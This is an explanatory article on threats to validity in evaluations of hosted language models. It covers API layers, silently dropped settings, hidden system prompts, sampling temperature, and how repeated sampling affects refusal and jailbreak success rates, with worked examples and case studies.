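# Threats to validity in evaluations of hosted language models

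## What does a researcher lose control of when testing a hosted model?

A hosted language model runs on the servers of a company, called the provider, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests over the internet. Most commercial models are hosted, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The provider may have developed the model or may rent out one that another company developed. Requests go through an API, an interface that lets one program ask another for something in a fixed format. Researchers send hosted models large numbers of test questions to learn what the models can do or how they behave. The answers depend on the model, but also on a good deal of other software that the researcher didn't write and can't inspect.

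In *Breaking the Silence*, written in 2023 and published in 2024, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella listed closed models among the threats to the validity of software engineering experiments. A threat to validity is something that could make a study's conclusion false even if its calculations are correct. One of their worries was that researchers could misjudge what caused an improvement. If a team improves on last year's tool, and both tools call the same hosted model, the gain may come from the team's idea or from an update the provider made in between.

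In the simplest kind of study, a researcher might put the same 500 questions to two hosted models, A and B, mark the answers, and find that A scores two percentage points higher, a net difference of ten questions. The researcher would like to conclude that A is better at this sort of question.

### The path of a request

Inference, or running a trained model to get an answer, produces the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities and picks either the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The sampling temperature determines how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats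 the process until the answer is complete.

Several other steps surround this loop. Their order inside the provider's servers can vary, but one of the 500 questions would pass through roughly these:

| Step | Who controls it | What the researcher can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A client library packs the question and settings into a request | The researcher | Everything |
| A gateway, if there is one, forwards the request to a provider | The gateway company, within the choices it offers | The reply and any error, but not the request as forwarded |
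| Safety filters check the question, the answer or both | The provider | A refusal code, if the provider sends one |
| The provider adds hidden instructions | The provider | At most, a suspicious token count |
| The server groups the request with others | The provider | Nothing about the other requests |
| The model computes logits | The provider | For some models, a few probabilities |
| Software picks each token | The provider, using the researcher's settings where the model accepts them | The resulting text |
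| The server sends the response | The provider | Text, model name, reason for stopping, token counts |

The API format a researcher uses can change a model's score. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API format and the standard one that most providers imitate, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks. Default settings also vary between test programs. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 across four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

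A gateway such as OpenRouter offers many providers' models through one interface, so it has to translate each request into the form the provider expects, and settings can get lost in the process. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B through OpenRouter, the provider Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The model performed the same at all three effort levels.

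Safety filters can stop a question before the model answers it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the API returns a refusal from Fable 5 as a successful response with a special stop reason, not as an error. A script that looks only for errors will treat the refusal as an answer and mark it wrong.

Hidden instructions are harder to detect. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells developers that it may insert system messages that they may not know about and that outrank their own instructions. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) easily detected one by asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API. The model gave the right date, which it could not have learned in training. When Willison then supplied the system prompt "speak french", the model gave the date in French, which showed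 that the hidden text was still in place.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compared the prompt lengths that providers report, in tokens, with the expected lengths. Anyone can compute the expected length for many open models, because the developer publishes the tokenizer and the template that wraps each message. Of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% deviated from the official template. That figure overstates how often providers secretly add to prompts, because only nine endpoints showed a constant surplus, of between one and 25 tokens. Others used a shorter template or reported counts that varied from call to call.

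The server then groups the request with others into a batch and processes them together to use its hardware efficiently. The rest of the batch depends on other customers' traffic, and the grouping can slightly change the computed numbers.

A researcher can't always tell from the name in a request which version of a model will run. A snapshot is a name tied to one fixed version, while an alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version, and the name alone doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot. On the page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the only snapshot listed has the same undated name as the model. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so a two-week test could start on one version and finish on another. Even a snapshot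 doesn't fix everything that affects the output. Anthropic promises constant weights (the numbers that training produced) for each model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

A request may also include earlier messages from the same session, which become part of the model's input. Asking 500 questions in one long session is therefore a different experiment from asking them in 500 separate requests. Researchers who use an API can usually control this history, because they choose which messages their script sends.

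A researcher gets fairly little information back from a hosted model. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, describes a response that contains the text, the model name, the reason the text ended, and token counts, including tokens used for reasoning. The response can also show which service tier the server used, which may differ from the one requested. With some models, a researcher can request the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position. OpenAI has deprecated the "system fingerprint" field, a code that helped developers notice changes in the backend.

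### Running the weights oneself

Researchers can download the weights of many models and run them on their own machines. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that the version is then fixed by definition, and that the researcher sees the full set of probabilities along with the text. Other users' requests don't share the batch, and no company adds instructions. Researchers can also report the setup in more detail. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how a model's persona drifts over long coding sessions, identifies Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a name, a provider and a range of dates. For Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran themselves, it gives the version of the inference software, the number format and the split across two processors.

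Results from a locally run model also shift a little with hardware and software, but the researcher can record both and keep them fixed. Cost is the larger obstacle to running a model locally. Sallou and colleagues put the price of running Falcon 180B, an open model they considered comparable to ChatGPT, at $29,495 a month on Amazon's cloud in 2023.

People often rent an open model from a third-party provider, but downloadable weights give control only to whoever is running them. Michaelov and colleagues therefore seem too generous in counting rental as a solution to the problem of knowing which version answered. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found score differences for every model it tested. Bad service caused part of this. Some providers returned empty answers or cut them off below the length limit they advertised, and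 Epoch AI marked failed requests wrong after up to three retries. Still, a researcher who had used just one of those providers would have reported the result as the model's score.

### What could produce the two points

Model A may simply be better than model B. But any of the following could also put it two points ahead:

- Luck. Another 500 questions, or a second run on the same ones, might put B in front.
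- Unequal settings. A researcher who leaves the reasoning effort alone gets the default, and defaults differ even within one company. In Anthropic's *Models overview* the default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Missing answers. Ten refusals, timeouts or truncated replies from B, on questions it would otherwise have got right, account for the whole gap.
- Hidden instructions that help one model or hinder the other.
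- A prompt, client library or marking script that happens to suit A's way of answering.
- Extra machinery. A provider may have connected one of the models to web search or some other tool, in which case the researcher is comparing a model with a larger system.
- A switch partway through, because an alias moved or because a gateway sent some of B's questions to a worse provider.
- Carry-over from earlier questions, if the script kept them in the same session.
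- Prior exposure. A's training data may have contained the questions. This can happen with local models too.

### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists sort problems like these by the kind of mistake each leads to. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) adapts a scheme of four kinds from the social sciences to experiments on how to train large models. The scheme works just as well for experiments on trained models.

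*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether a difference is more than noise. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs help to show how much noise there is. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how fairness audits of hosted models go out of date, had too few of them. Claude's results changed within five weeks, but the researchers had repeated the test on each model only once, so they couldn't tell a real change from ordinary variation.

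*Internal validity* concerns whether the thing the researcher varied caused the difference. For example, the reasoning setting was lost between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock, so someone who used that route to compare levels of effort would conclude that effort makes no difference to gpt-oss, even though the model never received the different levels.

*Construct validity* concerns whether a score measures what the researcher takes it to measure. In February 2026 a developer posted a complaint on OpenAI's forum titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing a scheduling agent and needed every run to use the same simulated date, so the prompt told four models to treat 6 February as the current date. Three returned that date. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, returned 12 February, and its reply referred to a system message that the developer had not written.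 In the developer's view, the test now measured how models handle contradictory dates rather than how well they schedule. With only one reply per model, the complaint shows that this can happen but not how often.

*External validity* concerns whether a result holds on another day, with another host or under other settings. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that the model offered under one name had changed since 2025, although the name had not. The researchers could not establish why, because the 2025 responses did not include a record of which model had produced them. Even if an audit from that year was accurate, it may not describe what customers get under the same name today.

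Researchers don't always agree on which kind of validity a provider's updates threaten. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) classes them as a threat to conclusion validity, while *DTScribe* (2026), a software engineering paper, puts them under internal validity. The classification depends largely on timing. If the provider replaces B halfway through the 500 questions, B's score mixes results from two models, which is a problem of internal validity. If the provider replaces B a month later, the comparison is still sound for the old model but no longer applies to the current one. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* also includes a small open model as a baseline that anyone can rerun, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't make the hosted models' scores more repeatable.

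Reproducibility is a separate matter, since it concerns only whether repeating the study gives the same result. If a gateway drops B's reasoning setting every time, B may trail by two points every time, and the repetition will make the researcher more confident in a wrong result. A result can also be correct even if nobody can reproduce it. Michaelov and colleagues mention a well-known comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions, so nobody can rerun the comparison, but that is no reason to think it was wrong.

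## How much do results depend on sampling temperature?

Researchers often leave the sampling temperature at the test program's default. Epoch AI found defaults ranging from 0 in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, for models behind an API, to 1 in the program OpenAI released with gpt-oss. A researcher who tests model A with one program and takes model B's score from someone who used another may therefore be comparing the models at different temperatures without noticing. How much this matters depends on the model and on what the researcher is measuring.

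### From logits to probabilities

If a model gives token $i$ the logit $z_i$, the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at $T=1$ are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At $T=0.5$, the scaled logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $T=2$, the probabilities are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

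Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The first token is $\exp(2/T)$ times as likely as the third, which is 2.7 times at $T=2$, 7.4 times at $T=1$ and 55 times at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and the first token's probability approaches 1, so sampling approaches greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at $T=0$, so software handles that setting by taking the top token.

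The formula also shows why the same temperature can affect two models differently. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature. If training left A's logits twice as spread out as B's, A at $T=1$ would be as predictable as B at $T=0.5$.

Many APIs also have two settings, top_k and top_p, that shorten the list of candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top_k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top_p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, a top_k of 2 removes the third token at every temperature. A top_p of 0.9 removes it at $T=1$, because the first two tokens' probabilities add up to 0.910. At $T=2$ they add up to 0.813, so the third token stays.

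That calculation assumes the software applies the temperature first. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) points out that some programs cut the list first, including llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. La Rosa ran Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.3 with a top_p of 0.95 on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. The model scored 16% when the software applied the temperature first and 37.5% when it cut the list first.

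### What the study counts

Suppose now that each of the three tokens is a complete answer. The table gives the chance of various results at four settings.

| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token in one draw | 100% | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Second token in one draw | 0% | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Two draws agree | 100% | 77% | 51% | 39% |
| Second token at least once in 10 draws | 0% | 71% | 94% | 97% |
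| Third token at least once in 100 draws | 0% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Raising the temperature can raise or lower average accuracy. It lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most probable token is the right answer and raises it where the second most probable token is right. A test contains questions of both sorts, so the changes partly cancel.

Many studies of programming and mathematics let the model try several times and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. If the second token is right, greedy decoding fails on every attempt, while ten draws at $T=1$ succeed 94% of the time. Agreement between runs, however, falls steadily as the temperature rises.

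If the third token is a rare harmful answer, a researcher who asks once at $T=0.5$ has a 1.6% chance of seeing it. Asking 100 times raises the chance to 80% at $T=0.5$ and to over 99.9% at $T=1$. Under strict greedy decoding, the harmful answer never appears, however often anyone asks. All these figures come from the same three logits, so researchers could disagree about whether this model is safe without any of them making a mistake.

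### Measured effects on accuracy

In an early study, Renze and Guven (2024) found no effect of temperature between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice problems, and people still cite that result to justify their settings. Some newer results agree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with everything else fixed. The share of questions that a model recalled completely changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. With models like these, a difference in temperature could not explain a two-point gap between A and B.

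Temperature affects some models' results much more than others'. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), six models attempted engineering tasks at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. The two Gemma 4 models' results hardly changed. The other four did worse as the temperature rose if they answered without reasoning first, and ministral-3 fell from 54% to 42%. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models stayed within 0.02 of their usual score between temperatures 0 and 1, but Falcon-7B's score for factual alignment dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

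La Rosa's experiment shows most clearly what goes wrong at higher temperatures. Thirteen open models answered 50 MMLU-Pro questions and 50 grade-school maths problems, three times each, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because many more of their responses ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. The broken responses from Llama-3.1-8B that La Rosa prints start sensibly and then turn into strings of unrelated words.

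Long answers are more vulnerable to this because they give the model more chances to sample an odd token, which then becomes part of the text it has to continue. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, 18% of 200-token answers and 33% of 400-token answers would be ruined. Consistent with this, the three models that La Rosa tested at still higher temperatures all broke down at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro than on the shorter maths problems. Excluding unlikely tokens from sampling restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, at least with the exclusion method that turned out to work best for each model.

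The comparison between models also changed with temperature. At 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a fifth as many parameters, both scored 48% on MMLU-Pro. At 1.0, Llama scored 38% and Qwen 47%, and at 1.3, Llama scored 10% and Qwen still scored 47%.

A temperature of 1.3 is above the usual defaults, though, and La Rosa concludes that twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy at a temperature of 1.0. The test also used only fifty questions, all about business, which is too few to settle the smaller changes. Hermes-3, for example, lost 11 points between 0.7 and 1.0 in one run and none in a rerun. It is also unclear whether reasoning protects a model from these losses. The engineering study suggests that it helps, but in La Rosa's check of Qwen3-8B, which used only 25 questions, the loss between 0.7 and 1.3 grew from 3 points to 10 with reasoning turned on.

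Lowering the temperature can also hurt performance. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compressed Qwen3-32B to two bits per weight. Under greedy decoding, the model got stuck repeating itself in 29% of its responses and scored 60.6%. At a temperature of 0.6, it did so in 18% and scored 65.0%. Few providers would serve a model compressed that heavily, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models, but a researcher who picks zero as the safe option should still check for loops.

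Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. One of the few exceptions is *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), which gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B programming prompts of declining quality at several temperatures. Temperature changed the pass rates somewhat, but worse prompts led to worse code at every temperature tested. Comparing two kinds of prompt on one model is more robust to temperature than comparing two models, because the logit scale and the tendency to break down are the same for both prompts.

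### Several attempts per question

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the success rate of four open models on individual questions in programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell.

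Orly and colleagues found that the typical best temperature changes with question difficulty, so the best temperature for an evaluation depends on how many attempts the model gets. With 100 attempts, the model will solve the easy questions at almost any reasonable temperature and miss the extremely hard ones at all of them, so the score depends on the questions it solves roughly once in 100 tries. With one attempt, the score depends on much easier questions.

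A researcher can deal with this by spreading the attempts over several temperatures, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) did with temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix of temperatures. For Mistral 7B on programming problems, the mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some number of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a separate single temperature for each number of attempts. An even spread did only a little worse than a well-chosen single temperature, so it is a reasonable fallback for someone who can't tune the temperature. If a leaderboard uses one fixed temperature to score models on both one attempt and 100 attempts, that temperature probably suits one of the two scores badly.

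### Refusals and harmful answers

Many safety tests put each harmful request to the model once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how reliable a single answer is. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, five times at each. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, the five labels differed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

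For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of the five runs on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate agreement, since the single run is one of the five. The average did not show this instability. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses had become less coherent. Disagreements between runs were concentrated in grey areas. Results were very unstable for requests for copyrighted text and almost perfectly stable for requests about self-harm.

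Some of the instability came from the main grading model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Larsen left at its default temperature of 1. It sometimes gave different labels to identical texts, which accounts for at least nine of the 81 requests on which the labels for Qwen 2.5's responses disagreed at temperature 0. A study that uses a model as its grader should report the grader's temperature as well as that of the model being tested.

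In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with the temperature, so the average can stay flat while the worst case gets worse.

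A hypothetical example with two requests shows how both can be true. At a low temperature, the first request never succeeds and the second succeeds 90% of the time. At a higher temperature, the rates are 2% and 88%. The average is 45% at both temperatures. But over 49 tries, the higher temperature raises the first request's chance of succeeding at least once from zero to 63%, while the second is practically certain to succeed at least once at either temperature.

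Comparing success rates based on different numbers of sampled answers can produce a false ranking of attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack based on varying the sampling settings and 31% for a rival method. The 89% was in effect the chance of at least one success in 392 answers, while the 31% came from one answer per request, so the two rates can't show which attack is better.

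*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran a real version of the 100-draw example, sending 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times each at a default temperature of 0.8. In a manual check, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer, although any single answer was unlikely to be harmful. With automatic graders, the figure for the same answers ranged from 50% to 100%. The choice of grader affected this result more than temperature affected the results of most studies above.

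Changing the temperature often has only a modest effect on the average failure rate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 answers per prompt from a small Gemma model at each temperature and found failure rates of 5.5% at 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In a second experiment with four models, some that looked alike after three answers per prompt had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two after many more. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests underestimate the risk and can rank models wrongly. The ranking claim is hard to assess because the shallow test used a graded score for each prompt, while the deep test used a failure rate for each answer. Also, drawing more answers makes an estimate of the average failure rate more precise but doesn't systematically raise it, though it does raise the chance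 of seeing at least one failure.

For some models, temperature doesn't change whether they pass a safety test. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-32B rose from 87.4% under greedy decoding to 90.1% at temperature 1. The paper calls this model markedly fragile to temperature, which seems too strong because the model already fails the test under greedy decoding.

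### Temperature zero, the default or a range

Some recent hosted models no longer accept a temperature. Where there is still a choice, researchers disagree about what to do with it.

The main argument for a temperature of zero is that it removes most of the randomness in sampling, so small differences are easier to see. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a test of whether models fix their own mistakes, adds that zero puts models with different temperature calibrations on the same footing. This follows from the formula, since greedy decoding uses only the order of the logits, not their spread. The paper's conclusions also held at 0.6.

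Setting the temperature to zero removes variation that the study may need to measure. Suppose model A would answer a question correctly 55% of the time at its normal setting, and model B 99% of the time. If the answer is a single token, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token, gives both models full marks. It will also miss a less likely harmful answer that thousands of users would come across. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at zero. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) set four models to zero and sent each programming request five times. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote nearly the same code each time, while Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B varied more.

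One reason to test at the provider's default temperature is that it is closer to what users encounter. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, used the defaults for four hosted models for this reason and because repeating trials at temperature zero would have been of little use. The study tested whether models warn against inferring causation from correlation. They did so in 92% to 100% of responses when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, and in 7% to 18% when it asked for business advice.

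Default temperatures differ between models. La Rosa found a default of 1.0 in the API documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.6 in the settings file that comes with Llama-3.1-8B, and a recommendation of 0.15 for some Mistral models. A comparison at the defaults therefore compares each model together with its temperature setting. This is fine for a customer choosing between two products, but it makes it harder for a scientist to work out why they differ. Okumura acknowledges that the defaults may not match. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the drop of more than 80 points happened within each model. The gap between 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 is not statistically significant, and even if it were, different defaults might account for some of it. An API default may also differ from the setting in a provider's own chat app.

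Testing at several temperatures shows whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of temperature. It would have shown that Llama and Qwen tied only because they were tested at 0.7. But it is expensive. Five temperatures with five runs each turn 500 questions into 12,500 requests per model, and the same money would pay for far more distinct questions. Testing several temperatures also makes cherry-picking easier, since reporting only the best of five results raises the score. And including temperatures that nobody uses, such as 1.3 for most models, can make a model look more fragile than it is in normal use.

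The right temperature depends on the claim. To say that customers will get better answers from A than from B, a researcher should use each provider's default and ask each question several times. A temperature of zero suits a comparison of two prompts on one model, where the aim is to detect a small effect. It can't support a claim that a model never does something, which requires many samples at the temperature people use. In all of these cases, rerunning 100 of the 500 questions at a second temperature takes little extra work. It would catch a collapse like Llama's, though it won't settle a two-point gap.

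## What happens when the temperature cannot be set, or the setting is ignored?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released models in 2026 that reject or ignore the temperature setting. With these models, a script written for older ones may stop with an error or collect answers at a temperature the researcher did not choose.

### Which recent models accept a temperature

Anthropic withdrew the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return a 400 (invalid request) error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings.

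OpenAI's reasoning models have long restricted the temperature setting, with some exceptions. A developer who asked a GPT-5 model for a temperature of 0.2 got an error stating that the model supports only the default of 1, according to *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users' tests found that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. A third thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request doesn't specify an effort, but GPT-5.5 doesn't, because their default efforts differ. A script that sets a temperature but no effort could therefore work on GPT-5.4 and fail on GPT-5.5.

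GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither a custom temperature nor the "none" level, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The November entry for GPT-6.2 announces no change to either. Astra also doesn't return token probabilities, which closes off a useful workaround. If $p_i$ is a token's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

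For the three-token example above, squaring 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the probabilities at $T=0.5$ without another request. With Astra, a researcher has to ask the same question many times to find out how much the answer varies.

Google first advised against changing the temperature and later began ignoring custom values. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) reports that Google told users of Gemini 3 to leave the temperature at 1 because lower values could make the model's hidden reasoning loop or weaken its maths. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that this model ignores custom values for temperature, top_k and top_p, but returns an error for custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition. A researcher who gets an error for a penalty might reasonably assume that the API would also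 have returned one if it had not applied the temperature.

In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google tells developers to remove the three sampling settings, which it has deprecated. Google (2026) published a separate guide to API changes for Gemini 4 Argon in October, so researchers shouldn't assume that Argon handles temperature the way the Flash models do.

### Why an error is the best outcome

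Suppose a researcher plans to test model B at temperature 0, and B doesn't support it.

| What happens to the setting | Reply | Researcher's record | Temperature used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider rejects it | An error | 0 | None, since there is no answer |
| A gateway or the provider drops it | A normal answer | 0 | The default |
| The script never sends it | A normal answer | 0 in the plan, nothing in the request | The default |

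If setting the temperature causes an error, the researcher has to change the plan and knows to report the default. If a gateway drops the setting without an error, the researcher will report a temperature of 0 in good faith, and a reviewer who checks the code will find a 0 there. Testing at several temperatures doesn't help, because the results will barely change and the researcher will conclude that the finding is robust to temperature. If the script never sends the setting, the problem is easier to catch, because anyone who inspects the request can see that the setting is missing.

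Gateways drop settings on purpose. OpenRouter warns that it silently ignores temperature, top_p and top_k for Opus 4.7, and that the request still succeeds. For GPT-5.6, OpenRouter strips several newer settings before forwarding a request to a provider that doesn't support them, so that requests still work when they fall back to another model. This default makes sense for a company's chatbot, whose customers would rather have an answer at the wrong temperature than no answer, but it is a bad one for an experiment.

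Researchers' own code can also remove the temperature setting. One developer in the *GPT-5 models* thread posted a line of code that removes the sampling settings for every model whose name begins with "o1", "o3", "o4" or "gpt-5". This prevents the error, but it also removes the temperature from requests to GPT-5.2, which would have accepted it at its default effort.

### The penetration-testing study

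Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how consistently four models behave when they repeatedly try to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server. Each model made 100 attempts, and Erdem meant to run all of them at a temperature of 0.3. The script sent that value to Google, OpenAI and a locally run Qwen model. Its requests to Anthropic contained no temperature, so Claude Sonnet 4 ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. Erdem discovered this later, when checking the source code against Anthropic's documentation.

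In the three-token example, two draws agree 93% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 but only 51% of the time at 1.0, which is a large difference for a study of consistency.

Server overload also affected Claude's runs. Erdem collected them in about seven hours one night in March 2026, when Anthropic's servers were short of capacity, and 91 of 1,135 calls returned an overload error. The script retried calls that exceeded a rate limit, but it recorded every other failed Anthropic call as a refusal. It also ended a run whenever a refusal came after the first two steps, so overload cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. Erdem's first draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. Erdem later checked the logs and found the same overload message for all 91 calls recorded as refusals.

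Claude succeeded in all 61 runs that were not interrupted by an overload. Its success rate is therefore 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures, well behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 85%, or 100% if they are excluded. The 100% figure is closer to what Erdem wanted to know, but it may be slightly too high, because longer runs make more calls and are more likely to hit an overload and be excluded.

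Both problems also affect the study's measure of variety, the number of different sequences of attack stages in 100 runs. Claude produced 28, and the other models produced between 48 and 98. The higher temperature probably made Claude's runs more varied, but they stopped after about three steps, and runs that short look much alike. The net effect of the two errors is unpredictable, so the 28 is little evidence of how Claude would behave at 0.3. Erdem sensibly leaves Claude out of this comparison and plans a rerun at temperature zero. But Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 for retirement from its API on 15 June 2026, so a rerun through the API after that date would need a different model.

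Overload errors are getting easier to identify. Since September 2026, OpenAI has used separate error codes for an overloaded model and for a customer whose traffic rises too quickly. Either error response may include a time to wait before retrying.

### The economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. Each model answered every version five times, and all the requests went through OpenRouter at temperature zero.

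To test whether the temperature setting had any effect, Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 one request through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5. OpenAI's own API rejects such a request with a 400 error, but through OpenRouter GPT-5.5 returned a normal six-token answer. Akimitsu concludes that OpenRouter had silently adjusted the request and that GPT-5.5 ran at its internal default temperature throughout the study.

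This is probably right, since OpenAI would otherwise have rejected the request. The answer itself is weak evidence, because six tokens sampled at a temperature of 1.5 would often look normal too. A better test is to ask a question with several plausible answers 20 times at each of two temperatures and compare how much the answers vary. If the three-token model ran at $T=1$, the probability that all 20 draws would return the first token is only 0.03%.

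Akimitsu's list of which models obeyed the temperature also seems to be wrong in places:

- It includes Claude models that answer without reasoning first. One of these was Opus 4.7, for which OpenRouter drops the setting.
- It excludes the whole GPT-5 family. But GPT-5.4 did not reason by default in this study, and the forum report suggests that it accepts a temperature in that mode.
- It excludes DeepSeek R1, because DeepSeek's documentation states that the model accepts a temperature without using it. That documentation covers DeepSeek's own API. When Akimitsu checked in May, OpenRouter offered R1 only through Azure and Novita, which may well apply the setting.

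Akimitsu also sent R1 the same problem twice at temperature zero and got two different derivations. This is consistent with the documentation but doesn't confirm it, because answers can vary at temperature zero even when the provider applies the setting.

The problem also affected live search, which xAI's documentation lists as the default for its Grok models. Akimitsu asked Grok 4.20 about current events three times through OpenRouter, with search on, off and unset. Each time, the model gave the reply that the prompt told it to give if it had no live data.

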